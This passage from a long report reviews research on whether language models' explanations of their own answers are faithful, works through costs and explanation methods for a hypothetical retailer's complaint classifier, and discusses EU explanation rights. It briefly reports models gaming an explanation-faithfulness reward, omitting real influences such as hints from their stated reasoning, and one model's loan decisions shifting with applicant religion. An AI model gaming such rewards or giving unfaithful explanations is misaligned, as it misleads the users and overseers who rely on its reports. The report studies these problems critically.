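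They trained Tulu-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are based on Llama 2. Each training run used 50,000 of these explanations, plus 10,000 general instructions to keep the model from forgetting other skills. As in Madsen and colleagues' tests, they then edited the text accordingly and checked whether the label changed. The table shows the attribution-style results, in per cent, before and after training.

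| Model and task | Labels changed by hiding the word | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, sentiment of tweets | 12.0 → 30.0 | 73.7 → 80.4 |
| 7B, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 19.9 → 45.7 | 76.0 → 68.5 |
| 7B, news topics (AG News) | 24.8 → 19.9 | 75.0 → 53.2 |
| 13B, sentiment of tweets | 14.0 → 25.5 | 71.2 → 78.8 |
| 13B, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 17.7 → 29.9 | 81.4 → 65.3 |
| 13B, news topics (AG News) | 18.5 → 28.1 | 81.5 → 59.7 |

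A rate of 30% for tweets is better than it looks because many tweets contain no single word whose removal would change the label. Even the explanations built for training changed it only 34.2% of the time for the smaller model and 30.4% for the larger one, and both models came fairly close to those limits.

Across all three styles, 15 of the 18 flip rates rose. Training on correct labels instead of explanations brought little or no improvement in most cases, so extra practice at the task doesn't explain the gains.

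The effect on accuracy is a more serious problem. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop, but both models lost about 22 points on news topics after training in the attribution style. After training in the redaction style, accuracy on news barely changed, but the larger model lost 11 points on sentence pairs. When a model gets worse at a task, hiding any word may become more likely to change its prediction. Hiding random words before and after training would have shown how much of the improvement this explains. The result for tweets is more convincing because accuracy on that task rose.

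#### New tasks and new styles

Both the test and the training signal depend on whether hiding words affects the label, so transfer to new tasks is the more interesting result. After the larger model was trained on tweets in the attribution style, its flip rate rose by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news. The other two styles transferred poorly.

Training in one style of explanation also helped with others. A model trained only to name important words in tweets got better at hiding them and at rewriting the tweet to reverse its label. The words it named also suited the task, including "hate" and "sad" for tweets but "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for news. So the model had not simply memorised a list of emotional words, although it could have chosen many of these words by guessing what a person would pick.

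When the prompt allowed any number of words, hiding the larger model's chosen words changed 43.5% of its labels for tweets, up from 23.4%. Longer lists have an unfair advantage on this measure, but the attribution style still performed better when Doi and colleagues compared lists of equal length. The other two styles did not consistently do so.

Building the training data took about 21 hours on an A100 graphics card for the smaller model and 30 for the larger one. Training took another 8 and 13 hours, respectively. This is modest for a single model, but a developer who changes the model would need to rebuild the data.

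### Rewarding explanations that mention real influences

A one-word explanation leaves out much of what people want to know. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained models to write ordinary sentences that mention an influence if and only if it changed the answer.

In one illustration, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and a model has to identify the reason. It chooses "to be helpful". Someone then inserts "secretly" into the description. The model's explanation should mention that word if its answer changes to "to take credit", and leave it out if the answer stays the same.

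The reward is 1 when the explanation follows this rule and 0 otherwise. For each prompt, the model writes 16 explanations, and reinforcement learning makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Half of the examples contain an insertion that changed the answer, so a model that always mentions the insertion is right only half the time.

The final score is the correlation, across a dataset, between an insertion's influence on the answer and whether the model mentions it. Suppose insertions change 50 out of 100 answers, and the model mentions the insertion in 40 of those cases and in 10 of the other 50. The correlation is 0.6. A model that mentioned every insertion would get a perfect acknowledgement rate in the usual hint experiment but show no correlation here.

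Cheah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on sentence pairs and questions about social situations. They inserted either a random word or an opinion, such as a teacher's belief in a wrong answer, and trained a separate model for each type of insertion. The new tasks were judging whether statements make sense and answering questions that require several facts.

| Model and insertion | Familiar tasks, before → after | New tasks, before → after |
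|---|---|---|
| Llama, random word | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Qwen, random word | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| Llama, opinion | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Qwen, opinion | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

The gains are large on familiar tasks. Cheah and colleagues describe generalisation to new tasks as effective, but only the results for Qwen with opinions clearly support this. Llama with opinions kept a smaller share of its gain, and both models stayed near zero with random words.

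Llama trained on random words scored only 0.057 when tested on opinions, compared with 0.038 for the untrained model. This gives little support to their suggestion that random words teach a more abstract rule. They cite a score of 0.178 as evidence that Llama learned something general from random words, but their detailed results list that score for the reverse case, a model trained on opinions and tested on random words.

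#### Knowing about an influence and mentioning it

In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained models on labelled examples to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. For Qwen, the correlation between its answers and the truth rose from 0.239 to 0.552 for random words and from −0.049 to 0.592 for opinions. But the trained models still tended to leave the influence out of their ordinary explanations, so training a model to answer direct questions about an influence does not necessarily teach it to mention that influence unprompted.

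#### What counts as a mention

The software checks whether the explanation contains the inserted word or a close variant. In one example, Qwen had to judge whether a sentence about a model posing as a footballer implies that she is "smilingly doing a shoot". Inserting "smilingly" changed its answer from "yes" to "maybe". Before training, Qwen explained that the first sentence doesn't mention smiling. This explanation received no credit because the software did not count "smiling" as a variant of "smilingly". A trained version gave the same reason but used the exact word, and received full credit.

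The opposite error is also possible. In another example, inserting "tutorially" into one answer option made Llama choose a different option. The trained model used the word while dismissing the alternatives and got full credit, although it did not say that the word had changed its answer.

Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways of gaming the reward. The trained models did not copy more of the prompt when they correctly mentioned an influence, but their explanations became shorter, especially when they mentioned no influence. A short explanation is less likely to name a harmless word, but it also gives the reader less information. More generally, rewarding how a model's reasoning looks can weaken the link between that reasoning and the model's behaviour.

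Two gaps make the results hard to interpret. Cheah and colleagues used the original model's answers to determine which insertions mattered, and did not update these judgments as training changed the model. They warn that some of the gain may come from this mismatch. They also did not measure whether accuracy changed. Training took about 60 hours per model on one consumer graphics card, so repeating the experiment to address both gaps would be practical.

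### Contradicting the explanation

Researchers can also search for better explanations without training the model. *FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds the opposite of an explanation to the question and checks whether the answer changes. For example, a model is asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. It answers no, and the explanation is that similar poles repel. If the answer changes to yes when the prompt states that similar poles attract, the explanation counts as faithful.

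*FaithLM* (2024), an earlier version, used Vicuna-7B or Phi-2 to answer the questions and GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 to write the explanations. The explaining model received its earlier attempts and their scores, then wrote a new explanation, for up to 20 rounds or until the answer flipped. The scores rose on all three datasets. The answering model's accuracy could not change because its parameters stayed the same, but a single explanation could take about 60 calls to language models.

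The rise in scores is weak evidence of faithfulness. The method allows up to 20 attempts and stops at the first success, so the success rate can only go up. Chuang and colleagues argue theoretically that the score is a sound measure, but contradicting an explanation also adds new information to the prompt. Telling a film-review classifier that the acting is terrible might well turn its label negative even if it had originally relied on the word "but". An explanation about the acting would then score well despite having nothing to do with the original answer.

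The explanations also became more similar to ones people had written for the same questions. This check is separate from the score, but it measures plausibility.

### Training a separate explainer

When researchers train a model to explain itself, they can't easily tell whether its explanations have improved or its behaviour has changed to fit them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by leaving the original model unchanged and training a copy to explain it.

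In the task closest to the hint experiments, they added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and recorded the original model's answers with and without it. The explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, to what. In another task, they replaced some of the original model's internal numbers with numbers from a different sentence. For example, if they put numbers from a sentence about Rome into one about Paris, the explainer had to predict whether "France" would become "Italy". The table shows how often each explainer got the complete prediction right for Qwen3-8B.

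| Explainer | Removing a hint | Replacing internal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings, but the large gap between Qwen and Llama on the hint task has a simpler explanation. A copy of Qwen has much the same knowledge as the original, so it can often predict the original's answer by answering the question itself without the hint. Llama has different knowledge and would make different mistakes. This hardly matters to a user who wants accurate predictions, but it means the gap is not evidence that the explainer can observe its own reasoning.

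In a third task, the explainer had to describe which texts activate a particular direction in the internal numbers of Llama-3.1-8B, such as one that responds to city names. A copy of the same model scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with existing descriptions, but the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when Li and colleagues first trained a conversion between the two models' internal numbers. This again suggests that similarity between the models matters more than whether a model is explaining itself.

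Training the explainer takes tens of thousands of examples but cannot affect the original model's accuracy. The tests apply the same kind of experiment as the training data to new cases, and the explainer can't raise its score by changing the model it describes. This makes the results easier to trust than those of the other training studies, though they cover only effects that researchers already know how to measure.

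Li and colleagues still advise checking such explanations with direct experiments when the stakes are high. A suspected hint is easy to test by deleting it and running the original model again. This takes a single forward pass, which is less computation than the explainer needs to write its prediction.

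## One deployed classifier: cost, access, users and legal duties

A hypothetical retailer uses an open language model to label customer complaints "refund", "repair" or "reject". The model has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads, and the complaints are about 1,000 tokens long. Customers whose complaints are rejected get an automatic letter, and some of them will ask why. The retailer's staff also need to know when to overrule the model.

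### What each explanation costs

Compute can conveniently be measured in forward passes over one complaint. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so with 8 billion parameters and 1,000 tokens, a forward pass takes about 2 × 8 billion × 1,000 = 16 trillion operations. A backward pass that goes only as far as the input embeddings takes about as many.

A simple gradient therefore takes about 2 passes. Integrated gradients (IG) with 20 steps takes about 40, consistent with the 20-fold difference in running time that Huang and Chan measured.

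Writing a 100-token explanation takes a tenth as much arithmetic as reading the complaint, or 0.1 passes, if the software has kept its intermediate results. If the customer asks a week later, the model must read the complaint again, which brings the total to 1.1 passes. The model also writes one token at a time, and for each token the hardware must fetch all the parameters from memory, which is 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. On a graphics card that performs 160 trillion operations per second and reads 2,000 GB per second, reading the complaint takes 0.1 seconds and writing the explanation takes 0.8. A simple gradient takes 0.2 seconds, although it needs 20 times the arithmetic of the written explanation. The gap narrows when the card writes many explanations at once, because one fetch then serves all of them.

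Attention weights need no extra arithmetic, but storing them takes memory. Each head has 1,000 × 1,000 weights, so 32 layers of 32 heads need about 2 GB at two bytes per weight. The weights for the last position, where the model produces the label, take only 2 MB. Attention rollout uses the weights for every position but averages them over the heads in each layer, and these averages take 64 MB.

The table shows how these figures change for longer complaints, and when the retailer wants an attribution for every token in a 200-token reply from the model. The unit of computation is one forward pass over a 1,000-token complaint. The gradient rows include the forward passes needed to compute the gradients.

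| | 1,000 tokens, one label | 10,000 tokens, one label | 1,000 tokens, 200-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the output | 1 | 11.5 | 1.2 |
| Simple gradient | 2 | 23 | 221 |
| IG, 20 steps | 40 | 460 | 4,400 |
| Written explanation, 100 tokens | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.1 |
| All attention weights | 2 GB | 205 GB | 3 GB |
| Attention from output positions only | 2 MB | 20 MB | 0.45 GB |

A complaint ten times as long has ten times as many tokens but a hundred times as many pairs of positions to compare. If the model represents each position with 4,096 numbers, these comparisons grow from under 2% of the arithmetic to about 14%, so the pass takes 11.5 times as much arithmetic instead of 10 times. Storage grows a hundredfold to 205 GB, more than most graphics cards hold. The written explanation hardly changes.

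Gradient methods need more computation for the 200-token reply because a backward pass gives the slopes for only one output at a time. A single forward pass can serve the whole reply, but the retailer then needs 200 backward passes over texts that average 1,100 tokens. With IG, this would take more than seven minutes on the card above. Explaining the probability of the whole reply at once takes far less computation, about 2.4 passes with a simple gradient or 48 with IG. But this adds the 200 sets of scores together, so a word that made one sentence of the reply more likely and another less likely could have a total score near zero.

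How much this matters depends on how many decisions need explaining. If the retailer gets 10,000 complaints a day, explaining every label with IG takes 400,000 passes, or about 11 hours on one card. If 100 customers ask for an explanation, explaining only their labels takes under seven minutes.

Explanation regularisation (ER) adds work before deployment, during annotation and training. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, because it also computes gradients for the parameters. Training three times over 5,000 complaints would therefore take the equivalent of 45,000 forward passes. By Etmann's rough count, a gradient penalty multiplies this by about 2.5, and the extra 67,500 passes would be enough to compute nearly 1,700 IG explanations. An attention penalty adds very little. The human work is probably the larger expense. Workers in ER-TEST needed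 110 seconds to mark a single sentence. Even at 110 seconds per complaint, marking 5,000 complaints would take 153 hours, and these complaints are far longer than a sentence.

### What a closed model leaves out

If the retailer rented a closed model instead, it would usually only send and receive text, while the attention weights and gradients stayed on the provider's computers. It also couldn't use ER, because ER changes the quantity that training minimises.

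Even the model's reasoning may be incomplete. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of the reasoning. Young found that hints appeared far more often in models' full reasoning than in their replies, and a summary could omit them too. If a summary doesn't mention an influence, the retailer can't tell whether the full reasoning did.

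The retailer can still edit a complaint and send it again. Leaving out each sentence in turn from a 40-sentence complaint takes about 40 passes, the same as IG, and works with any model that returns a label. Without probabilities, though, the retailer can detect an edit's effect only if the label changes. It could also compute IG on an open model that usually gives the same labels, but the scores would explain the open model's decision.

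### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An explanation helps the retailer's staff check a label only if they react differently to explanations of right and wrong labels. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) with 308 people and a fictional model called Theta. They chose factual questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot, such as whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. Theta's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The explanations gave reasons to believe the answer and were not presented as descriptions of how the model had reached it.

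| What came with the answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more often with Theta's answers, whether right or wrong, so their accuracy fell from 21.8% to 17.2% when Theta was wrong. People without any help preferred the wrong answers because the questions were designed to mislead. People agreed more often with right answers than with wrong ones only when they had sources, even though they opened a link in only about a quarter of cases.

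By these figures, explanations would raise people's overall accuracy whenever the model is right more than about 29% of the time, but they would do so by making people follow the model more. If the model were right 90% of the time, people who saw explanations would be right 72% of the time, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer. This effect would not help a retailer that pays staff to catch wrong labels.

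Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied less on those answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations. One explanation stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. However, Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so something else about those three questions may have contributed to the difference.

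Palod and colleagues compared more kinds of explanation. They gave 125 high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that they could understand but mostly could not solve. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of which were wrong. In the table, the share of wrong answers accepted can be calculated from the other two columns.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
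|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by about 2. It also led to as many correct judgements as showing them arguments for and against the answer. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that reasoning, like one-sided explanations, persuades people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided explanations help them tell the difference. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, although the researchers report that explanations increased this "false trust".

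Each group made only about 200 judgements, so even the gap between 53.8% and 60.4% could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.2). The two-sided version still looks like the best one for the retailer to try, because it was the only one where people accepted clearly fewer wrong answers.

Both studies used written explanations, so neither shows how staff would react to a heatmap from attention or IG. Palod and colleagues cite work on older AI systems by Bansal and colleagues, who also found that explanations made people more likely to agree with the system, whether or not it was right.

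### Usefulness as a standard

Because faithfulness is hard to test, one could judge an explanation by what people can do with it. Herrewijnen and colleagues argued in July 2026 that evaluations of models' explanations of their own answers should also include this standard, which they call actionability.

They argue that ablation, or hiding words, proves little if a language model may also give different answers to the same prompt, change its answer when a comma is removed, or answer from general knowledge after the evidence is hidden. They therefore suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument that a person can assess, whatever process produced the answer. For example, a doctor could read the evidence for and against each of several diagnoses before deciding.

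This works when the reader can check the argument. Suppose the model's explanation cites the customer's report of a burning charger in the third paragraph. An employee can read that paragraph and decide whether it justifies a refund, and it hardly matters whether the charger affected the model's label. But a rejected customer who asks why wants the actual reason, and a good argument for rejection may have played no part in the decision.

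Herrewijnen and colleagues accept much of this. They write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and call actionability a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute for it". But if safe use depends on faithfulness, and the existing tests of faithfulness don't work for language models, then showing that an explanation is useful doesn't establish that it is safe to use. They also offer no experiment of their own.

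People's impressions of usefulness are a particularly poor guide. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how actionable each response was. Adding an explanation raised the average from 2.6 to 5.1 for right answers and from 2.9 to 5.3 for wrong ones. Participants in a study by Palod and colleagues rated full reasoning and summaries the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although full reasoning tied for the most correct judgements. Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one explanation at a time trusted unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones.

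If the retailer wants to know whether explanations are useful, it should measure people's decisions instead of their satisfaction. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose comparing people's accuracy, time and harmful overrides with and without explanations. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) adds a measure that would suit complaint staff: the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after a person points out the faulty step.

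### What EU law asks for

#### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good. A court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what she was entitled to know.

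In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 on the right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. When a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, they can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible so that they can contest the decision. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and that a system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

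The Court also suggested that it might be enough for the company to tell the person how far different personal data "would have led to a different result", according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). If a company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

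This right covers the retailer's automatic letters if a rejected complaint affects the customer significantly enough. It probably doesn't apply if employees actually decide each case and use the label only as advice.

#### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, which can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Under *Article 86* (current text from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk), people affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used the AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure, and must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

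Annex III covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so an ordinary complaints classifier would probably fall outside it. If the retailer used the same model to judge whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, Article 86 could apply.

The start date of the right in Article 86 is not entirely clear, but on the Act's wording it has applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act began to apply in general. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended list of dates, which the compliance company Holistic AI reproduces in *Article 113*, does not postpone it.

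But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, so they don't apply until December 2027. A company could argue that until then no system is legally high-risk and nobody can use the right. A customer could answer that Article 86 refers to the systems listed in Annex III, which already exists. The amendment's stated reasons for the delay concern only the obligations in Chapter III and don't settle which reading is correct.

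Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may therefore add little to the GDPR in practice. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants authorities to apply the Dun & Bradstreet ruling to Article 86 as well. BEUC says an explanation should cover the system's purpose, the specific data it used and how these led to the outcome. This is a campaign group's interpretation, but both laws use the word "meaningful", and it would be odd if the same explanation were meaningful under only one of them.

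#### Which methods could meet these duties

The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, and "concise" and "intelligible" rule out most raw output from the methods that look inside the model. A list of 1,000 attention weights or IG scores is neither concise nor intelligible, and a formula has the same problem. The retailer could use IG to find the two or three sentences that seem to matter most, check them by ablation, and describe them in plain words. Attention could also identify candidate sentences, but it would not show which way each one pushed the label.

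A written explanation from the model is easy to read, but it might not match the result, like the one Dun & Bradstreet gave a customer. The retailer could let the model draft the letter from findings the retailer has already tested, as long as someone checks the draft against those findings.

ER cannot meet either duty, because it doesn't produce an explanation. The retailer might use it to try to reduce the model's reliance on names or postcodes, but could not truthfully tell a customer on that basis alone that the model doesn't use them, since training can change the attributions without removing the reliance.

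The explanation the Court suggested requires none of the four methods. Suppose the customer reported a fault 45 days after delivery. The retailer can change the 45 to 20, run the model again and see whether "reject" becomes "refund". If it does, the letter can state that an earlier report would have changed the result. This takes one forward pass, works with a closed model and describes behaviour the retailer has observed. The retailer should try several dates and wordings, because a language model may not apply a sharp limit and might react to the edit for some other reason.

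A true statement of this kind can still mislead. Some of Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions changed when the applicant's religion was changed. Changing the applicant's debt might have reversed the same decisions, so a lender could mention the debt and leave out religion. To guard against this, the retailer would have to make the same paired edits to names, religion and other sensitive details across many complaints, and report any effect it finds in its explanations.

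Under Article 86, the retailer would also have to explain the system's role in the procedure. That role depends on whether an employee read the application, saw the label first and had the time and authority to overrule it, which no analysis of the model can show. The retailer therefore has to record these facts when it makes the decision. It also needs to keep the exact prompt and model version, especially if a provider can replace a closed model without notice. Otherwise, the retailer may test and explain a different system from the one that rejected the customer.
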